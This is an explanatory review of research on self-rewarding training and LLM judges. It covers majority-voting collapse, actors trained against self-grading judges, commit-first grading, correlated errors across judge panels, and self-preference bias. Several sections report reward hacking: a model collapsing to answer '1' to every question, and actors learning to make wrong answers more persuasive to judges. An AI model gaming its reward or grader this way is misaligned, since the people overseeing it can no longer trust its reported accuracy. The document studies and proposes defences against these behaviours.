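*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding. In its version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's probability of generating it. In each round, the model generates n pairs of answers, and training shifts probability towards the likelier answer in each pair. With unlimited data and β = 1, this would square every probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

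The proof requires a weak drift penalty and makes three main assumptions:

- The class of models under consideration includes the ideal result of the update.
- The model's top answer has a probability of at least c, for every prompt and in every round.
- The top answer always leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, γ (measured as a difference in log-probability).

The theorem concerns prompts on which the final model is still unsure, meaning that its own top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds, the share of such prompts is, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, at most about:

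1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ measures how unsure the starting model was. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the top answer, so a model whose top answers all had a probability of 1% would have a κ of 100. Using four times as much data per round roughly halves the bound. The term with κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues say this explains why repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. They also prove that a single round can fail on a sizeable share of prompts if κ is large compared with n.

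The claim about poor starts is weaker than it looks, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Since c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ can't be greater than 1/c. The term that fades with extra rounds is therefore never larger than the 1/√c term added to it.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem is only about how confident the model is, so a model that answered "1" to every question with complete certainty would satisfy it even though most of its answers would be wrong.

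Log-probability also differs from a written verdict. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop grades an answer against a rubric and can give full marks to something the model would rarely write, whereas log-probability always ranks the model's most likely answer highest. The two methods also have different biases. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below 1. When He and colleagues used probability as the reward, answers became too short, while written grades had made Yuan and colleagues' model more long-winded. The proof is therefore more informative about confidence rewards and majority voting than about the systems that gave self-rewarding its name.

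### Majority voting and its collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority voting as the only reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model attempted each question 32 times. The questions came from existing collections, so the model didn't also write them.

In the early results, training on each of three sets of questions raised the model's average score on separate competition problems to a peak of roughly double its starting level. With two of the sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers.

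The third set, DAPO, contained about 17,000 harder problems. The score peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept bringing gains. The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. By step 1,200 the model gave the same final answer, 1, to every question, along with random scraps of text such as "drained" and "MemoryStream".

This is a pure form of reward hacking. If all 32 attempts give the answer 1, they agree and earn the full reward, whatever the question was. Always giving the same answer therefore maximizes the reward, and on hard questions it may be easier to learn than how to solve them.

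Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with a small set of questions with known answers (1% of DAPO was enough).
- They had the original model vote once, in advance, and kept its answers as a fixed key. Training then stayed stable and reached similar scores. The key was still wrong wherever the original majority was wrong, but the actor could no longer change it.
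- They trained on only the easiest third of the questions. The model didn't collapse in three passes through them, though it might have done so later.

### How long it lasts

He et al. looked for a version that would not collapse. They tested five rewards based on confidence or agreement on a smaller Qwen model and the DAPO questions, adjusting four training settings for each reward. Nearly every combination eventually declined. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

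In runs of 600 steps, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 questions for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong still improved the model on other problems, so the early gains can't come only from learning correct answers.

How soon training collapses also depends on the starting model. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the point at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, it ranged from step 14 to step 195 across seven models. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers, so briefly training candidate models until they collapse could help a developer choose a base model. He and colleagues define the reward's accuracy by comparison with the correct answers, although they say the Model Collapse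 Step needs no answer key.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why training on more questions can make a model more likely to give them all the same answer. Some of the model's weights mainly affect one question, while others shift the answers to all questions at once, for instance by making the number 1 more likely. With N questions, the weights specific to each one get only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared weights get the signal from every question. Adding questions therefore slows the model in settling on a separate answer to each one, without slowing the shared drift. If the drift goes far enough first, the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

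Ding's basic model has two possible answers per question and three attempts at each. In simulations, collapse sets in at roughly:

λ² × N × G = 2.6

Here λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G gets smaller as the starting model gets more confident. The following figures assume λ = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. If the model initially gives its preferred answer to each question 62% of the time, the critical number is about 500 questions. At 70% it is about 1,900. Above 79%, the model shouldn't collapse however many questions there are. This may partly explain why the easiest third of DAPO was safer, since it had fewer questions and they were more likely to have a clear favourite answer.

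In a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, Ding found that removing the shared influence prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought the collapse back. That is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in small networks. The theory is much less useful for forecasting, since predictions based on the network's initial state were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. Adding a bonus for using a variety of answers didn't solve the problem, because the network collapsed in a different way and still lost accuracy.

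### Self-grading in laboratories' recipes

Two Chinese laboratories have published training recipes that have a model grade itself at a much larger scale, and both tie the grader to evidence from outside the self-grading loop.

When Moonshot AI's Kimi team released its K2 model in 2025, it described a system in which the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing research reports. According to a summary of the technical report, *Kimi K2*, the critic first learned from existing preference data, then compared the actor's answers in pairs using several kinds of rubric, some written by people.

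The critic also kept training on attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming. It can therefore be corrected when it prefers a wrong solution, unlike the meta-judge of 2024. This helps it judge reports only to the extent that skill at judging mathematics carries over, which seems plausible for factual and logical errors but less so for style or usefulness.

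In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) applied self-grading to mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. Checking only the final answer isn't enough for these proofs, because a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning and many theorems have no numerical answer. They also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws.

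They began by having mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier then trained to predict those scores, with this reward:

verifier's reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

This left a loophole, because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 while inventing the errors it listed. The researchers therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to train a meta-verifier, which checked whether the alleged errors existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier measured this quality, so the improvement is partly due to the verifier learning to satisfy its own grader.

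The actor started from the verifier's weights and trained to write a proof followed by an assessment of it:

actor's reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment)

The verifier supplied the proof score, and the meta-verifier rated the quality of the actor's assessment of its own proof. If the proof is worthless, an actor that calls it perfect gets a reward of 0, while one that identifies the errors and gives the proof 0 gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The actor therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and a much higher one for proving the theorem.

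As the actor improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Human labelling was slow, so Shao and colleagues largely automated it. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of an error. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reports of an error, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

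The meta-verifier does much the same job as the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The important difference is that the meta-verifier was trained on experts' ratings, while the meta-judge relied only on its own judgments.

For the hardest competition problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Because the same model wrote and checked the proofs, a proof that passed every check could still contain an error the model had repeatedly missed, so mathematicians graded the results. They found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

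## Wrong answers that several judges accept

A model that grades its own work can miss the same mistake every time. Adding judges may not catch it, even if three models from three developers all accept the answer, because language models make many of the same mistakes. Training can also steer an actor towards wrong answers that all three accept. On questions with a single right answer, having the judge work out its own answer first has helped more than adding judges.

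### An audit with hidden answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer the grade-school problems in GSM8K and grade their own answers. The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and two rounds of training, each with three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
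3. DPO trains the model to prefer an answer it accepted over one it rejected for the same question.

Zhou also kept the correct answers to 1,319 separate test questions, and a program compared the model's final answers with them. Neither the actor nor the judge saw the correct answers, and training did not use them, so the model could not learn to satisfy this check.

Averaged over three runs, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The difference between the two, called the judge–truth gap, reached 0.74. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy was still flat.

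Zhou got these numbers by keeping the actor's accuracy low, making it reply in a short fixed format with its usual reasoning turned off. When the same model could reason normally, it got 84% of a similar set of questions right, and the gap after training was only about 0.09. So the main result shows what can happen when an actor gets most questions wrong, and it doesn't mean that a capable model will do this on easy arithmetic.

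If the task is hard enough, the gap appears even when the model's reasoning isn't suppressed. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model write programs with full reasoning, and 30% of them passed hidden tests. When the model judged its own programs, its acceptance rate was 28 percentage points higher than that, even before any optimisation.

A control experiment points to the judge as the cause. When the model was trained with the same algorithm and questions but rewarded for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap hardly changed.

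The main change was in the wrong answers. Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade the actor's mistakes from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge accepted 65% of the earlier mistakes and 89% of the later ones, although the actor made about as many mistakes after training as before. The later mistakes were shorter on average, rather than padded to impress the judge. They were neatly laid out but had errors in the arithmetic.

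### How acceptance can rise without accuracy

Every answer that a judge accepts is either right or wrong, so:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the mildest of Zhou's three runs, these were 0.965 and 0.906 after training. With an accuracy of 0.20, that gives:

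0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906 = 0.193 + 0.725 = 0.918

Before training, the judge's true-positive rate was practically the same, at 0.964, but its false-positive rate was only 0.651, so almost all of the additional answers it accepted after training were wrong. The judge's approval also became nearly useless as evidence that an answer was right. When 20% of all answers were right, an accepted answer had a 28% chance of being right before training and a 21% chance afterwards.

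Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the equation gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, which makes both rates 1. The second term then disappears and the first becomes 1 − accuracy, so:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

An actor that is usually right leaves little room for a gap, however gullible the judge. Zhou's results follow this pattern:

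| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4B model, normal reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Zhou describes the bound as falsifiable. But if it uses the actor's current accuracy, no experiment could violate it, because acceptance can't exceed 100%. The table uses the actor's accuracy before training, and that version can fail if training makes the actor worse.

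It did fail in a later experiment. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The models wrote out their solutions, and a frozen judge graded them without an answer key. The smaller model started at 33% accuracy, so the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy could be at most 0.67 if accuracy did not fall. After 150 steps with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the judge accepted practically every answer but only 2% were correct, a gap of about 0.98.

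Wang tried 12 combinations of actor and judge. Acceptance rose in all 11 where it was recorded, but no combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the larger actor gained about 5 points. The smaller actor showed no clear gain even then, so the judge can't be the only reason it didn't improve.

The mistakes can be as ordinary as an addition error. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The actor correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the total.

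Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment five times with Google's Gemma 3 12B as both actor and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no real change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. The settings were the same, so whether the actor learns to get more wrong answers accepted seems to depend partly on chance.

### Larger judges, other families and a panel

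Zhou then showed the Qwen actor's answers to judges that had played no part in its training. This table gives the share of wrong answers that each one accepted in the mildest run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the actor's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

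The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone, so adding the other two judges made almost no difference. The panel's average over the three runs was 65%.

The actor had trained only on its own model's verdicts, so it can't have been exploiting quirks of Llama or Gemma. Yet after training, all three judges accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, no judge had accepted the earlier version.

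When Zhou rewarded only the answers that all three judges accepted during training, the share of wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't improve. Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%, so the actor had apparently learned what persuades judges in general.

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks, and different models rate similar answers as plausible. An invented example shows why this weakens a panel. Suppose half of an actor's wrong answers look clumsy and half look polished, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the polished ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. Instead, all three accept 26% (the average of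 0.2³ and 0.8³), because they tend to fail on the same answers. If training then makes every wrong answer polished, all three accept 51%.

Changing the voting rule doesn't help. Zhou proves that under any rule where an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, the panel accepts wrong answers more often as they become more plausible. Such rules include majority, unanimous and weighted voting.

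The proof assumes that plausibility is the only thing the judges have in common and that each of them responds to it. The figures in the table are mixed evidence that real judges fit this description. If the three judges had kept their individual error rates but made unrelated mistakes, the panel would have passed 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. It actually passed 44% and 55%. So before training, much of the panel's weakness came from overlapping mistakes, while afterwards the larger problem was that the individual judges had become easy to fool.

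### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou instructed it to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure.

Commit-first grading, a small change in procedure, worked far better. The judge must write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and it accepts the actor's answer only if the two match. The judge could still see the actor's answer throughout, but its false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in the sample of 128 questions. A Llama judge's rate fell similarly, to 0.035.

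Hiding the actor's answer until the judge had finished gave similar results on the full test set. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

This works because a judge that answers independently can only accept a wrong answer by making the same mistake itself. That can't happen more often than it makes mistakes of any kind:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

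Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems that the actor got wrong, so if it had solved them independently, it would have accepted at most 7% of the actor's wrong answers. When instructed to check the working, it accepted them at ten times that rate, which suggests that the answer it was shown influenced its own solution.

However, some of the improvement may come from letting the judge think for longer, rather than from its independence. This model got about 20% of the questions right as an actor with its reasoning suppressed, but 93% as an independent solver. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), while the independent solver could reason and write up to 2,048.

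Zhou also used the independent solver's verdict as the training reward. Over three runs with the Qwen actor, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the actor from earning rewards for mistakes, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat. The method also kept the gap near zero in three runs with the Gemma actor, although ordinary self-grading had done the same with the random seed used in one of them.

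#### When the judge can't solve the task

The ceiling is only useful if the judge is good at the task. In Zhou's programming experiment, a judge picked its favourite from 16 attempts at each problem. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, answering first cut the gap between acceptance and hidden test results from 0.38 to 0.23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, answering first widened the gap from 0.59 to 0.64. A sizeable gap remained even with a 14-billion-parameter judge, which did no better than the 8-billion one.

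*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the method on stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for each task in batches of eight, and the two best programs so far served as examples for the next batch. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests measured whether the program really worked.

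One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The winning program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. Opus found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests, whereas none did with commit-first grading.

The other informative task was to parse written durations. Ordinary grading gave high scores to 37 and 41 faulty programs, and commit-first grading gave high scores to 50 and 75. Opus's solution accepted some malformed input, so programs with the same bug matched it. In one run, the programs ended up at 67% on the hidden tests, exactly the same as the judge's faulty solution, and received a score of 0.99.

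Gozel suggests first testing whether the judge can solve the tasks itself, a check that cost only pence here. Opus solved the interval task in one of three tries, so its success with commit-first grading may have involved some luck. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times and, as an ordinary judge, was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. Neither model solved the duration task. The experiment is small, and on the other two tasks Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start. Gozel also discloses a commercial interest as the founder of a company that assesses automated graders. Still, it makes sense that a judge's ability on the particular task matters more than its general rank.

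Commit-first grading also needs answers that can be matched. Matching is easy for a number, harder for a program, which can be correct in many forms, and nearly impossible for an essay. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests that the judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead. Another option is to give the judge evidence beyond plausibility, such as the source text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), all three judges did better when they had the source. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are right, were 0.34 to 0.48 with the source and 0.19 to 0.22 without it.

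Developers who use off-the-shelf grading software probably don't have this protection. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight popular packages and found that none used commit-first grading. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the answer already in view, similar to the one that failed in Zhou's test. All nine share a typo, so they seem to descend from one prompt.

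### How alike models' mistakes are

Zhou's panel faced answers that training had made persuasive. But models also share many mistakes without any such pressure.

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to measure, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

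Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

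The adjustment matters because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Scores rose with capability in a comparison limited to models from different developers.

Errors that models share affect grading directly. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to mark others' and found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks their errors as correct when it shares them. It also underrates stronger models, because it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. This bias is related to the favouritism some judges show towards their own writing.

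#### What a panel is worth

Statisticians can express this overlap as a number of effective votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As the correlation between ten judges rises from 0 to 1, the number of independent judges they are equivalent to falls from ten to one. As the number of judges n grows, this equivalent number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.39 no number of judges is equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones.

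Three papers applied this formula to real panels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping data.

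| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts from several families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

So agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 91% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. (The correct answer was the majority view of the 100 people, so some of these items may be open to dispute.)

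Choosing judges by effective votes alone would be a mistake, because the number doesn't measure accuracy. The three frontier models had similar blind spots and the fewest effective votes in the table, but their majority verdict was right 93% of the time on a set of 400 pairs. The ten open-weight judges had more varied blind spots, and their majority verdict was right 60% of the time, with ties counted as errors.

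It is less clear whether a panel beats its best member. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two datasets and roughly tied with it on the third. That comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best one. The SynthAVE panel, however, did better than all of its members.

Judges still share some errors when they grade against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 paper on rubric grading, compared three LLM judges with another kind of automated grader on answers to health questions. When that grader was wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

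### Where a judge from another family helps

None of this means that the choice of judge is unimportant. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both actors and judges on nine benchmarks. They measured how much a judge is worth by supposing that the actor keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

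By this measure, Zhou's self-grading judge was worth about 7 points before training and 1 point afterwards.

Judges gained the most when they checked a model from another family, less when they checked another model from their own family, and the least when they checked themselves. The more an actor's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Training models to reason made them better at judging other families but worse at judging themselves, possibly because such models already check their work as they go, so a second check by the same model may add little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers.

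Judges helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. They helped less with factual questions, because a judge that lacks the relevant fact can't check the answer, whichever model family the judge belongs to.

These actors hadn't been trained to get the judge's approval, which probably explains why the results look more encouraging than Zhou's. Using a judge from another family still helped under training. When Zhou trained the Qwen actor with Llama as its judge, the gap was 0.40, compared with 0.61 when the actor judged itself. But a grader that overstates accuracy by 40 points is still too unreliable to depend on.

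Using a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee that it will reject wrong answers, either. Wang compared three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all grading the same small Qwen actor. Late in training, the Qwen judge accepted 47% of the actor's wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%. The Qwen judge had also been the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began. Across all 12 of Wang's combinations, judges that were better at this before training tended to be fooled less. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) likewise found that a judge stronger than the actor can pick out the actor's better answers without an answer key.

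Combining strong and weak judges is another way to get some independence. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the best three frontier judges alone did better.

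Panels of judges from other model families may be more useful for auditing a training run than for supplying its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a single judge awarding credit for each item on a rubric. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers, but their grades were not part of the reward.

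When the weak GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers examined the rubric items for which the actor had just started to earn credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge typically gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or accepted a point that the answer had never made.

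A stronger judge did not make up for a poor rubric. Graders using the rubric still preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge, while graders without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points but was less accurate and less concise.

The panel could flag wrongly credited answers partly because the actor had no chance to learn what the panel would accept. The panel counted a credited answer as wrong only when all three members rejected it, so the reported rates leave out any wrong answer that even one member accepted.

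## How judges treat work they wrote themselves

A model that grades its own work may share the actor's blind spots, as any similar judge might. It may also be more generous because of who wrote the work, how it is worded, or where it appears in the conversation. All of these raise the marks a model gives itself, so comparing its scores for different authors can't separate them. More careful experiments can:

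| Effect | What the judge does | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Picks its own answer over an equal or better one | Replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer |
| Familiar wording | Favours text that it finds easy to predict | Compare its own text with equally predictable text by others |
| Self-attribution | Goes easier on work that the conversation presents as its own | Move the same text into or out of the judge's side of the conversation |

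Self-attribution is easy to remedy by starting a new conversation. The other two effects are harder to remove, although much of what researchers first measured as self-preference probably just reflected the difficulty of grading hard questions.

### Preference and recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two unlabelled summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by a person or another model. For any two of the models, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, which couldn't happen if both were measuring the same quality accurately.

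The models could also identify their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time after extra training on 500 articles. The versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, so Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own work because they recognise it.

The models' choices were sensitive to the order of the two summaries, though. When the researchers swapped it, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, so they averaged over both orders to correct for this. A more serious problem is that they had no human ratings of which summary in each pair was better, so a model that wrote better summaries could look biased.

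### How much of the preference is deserved

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers instead. Eleven judges compared their own answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems were generally better judges. They also picked their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5 72B, the strongest judge, picked its own answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was the right one 97% of the time.

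But when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true. Suppose that in 100 comparisons where exactly one answer is right, the judge's own answer is right in 95. If it picks its own answer in all 95 of those cases and in 86% of the other five, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct. This judge would do little harm to a benchmark average, but it would miss most of its own mistakes.

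There is another possible explanation for the 86%. A model that got a question wrong probably finds that question hard, so it may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the comparison needed to test this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the better answer it was competing against. The self-preference is then:

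surplus = chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer

They applied this to four earlier experimental set-ups, covering 37,448 queries. On average, the comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias, and only about half of the findings remained statistically significant. These are some of the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge:

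| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Surplus over other models' wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |

The 89.6% figure understates the remaining problem. The original measure counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as bias, so a judge that chose at random would score 50%, and any sensible baseline would remove most of that. The surplus over the baseline is more informative, and for the largest models in the table it is around 20 percentage points. In mathematics, the surplus was significant for only two of 11 judges. One was Qwen2.5 72B, also at 20 points, but that result is based on just 20 questions.

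GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries disappeared in this comparison. It was 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for its own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker summaries. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided which summaries were weaker, and its opinion is less reliable than an answer key.

The comparison also doesn't control for differences between the two wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question, the judge may have answered B and the other model C. Some of the surplus could therefore come from the judge repeating the mistake that led it to answer B, even if it can't identify which answer is its own.

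#### Some models mark themselves down

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on everyday requests, which have no answer key. The study paired answers whose quality scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times.

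Of the 20 models tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs. In pairs where it had written neither answer, it chose a given one 43% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs, compared with 42% for a given answer when it had written neither. These differences may partly reflect the kind of answer each model prefers. For example, a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would appear to favour itself.

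Yang and colleagues then had the more biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference differently, by subtracting a more neutral judgment from the score a model gave itself. They found that the style of the text and the judge's later training data both affect self-preference.

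### Self-preference with a rubric

A rubric might seem to leave less room for favouritism, because the judge only has to say whether an answer meets each item. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges. They looked only at items that an answer had failed and calculated:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

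A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In one test, each item was a simple instruction that a program could check, such as using no commas. Eleven judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. In another test, the judges had to say whether a program would pass each of its unit tests. Most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

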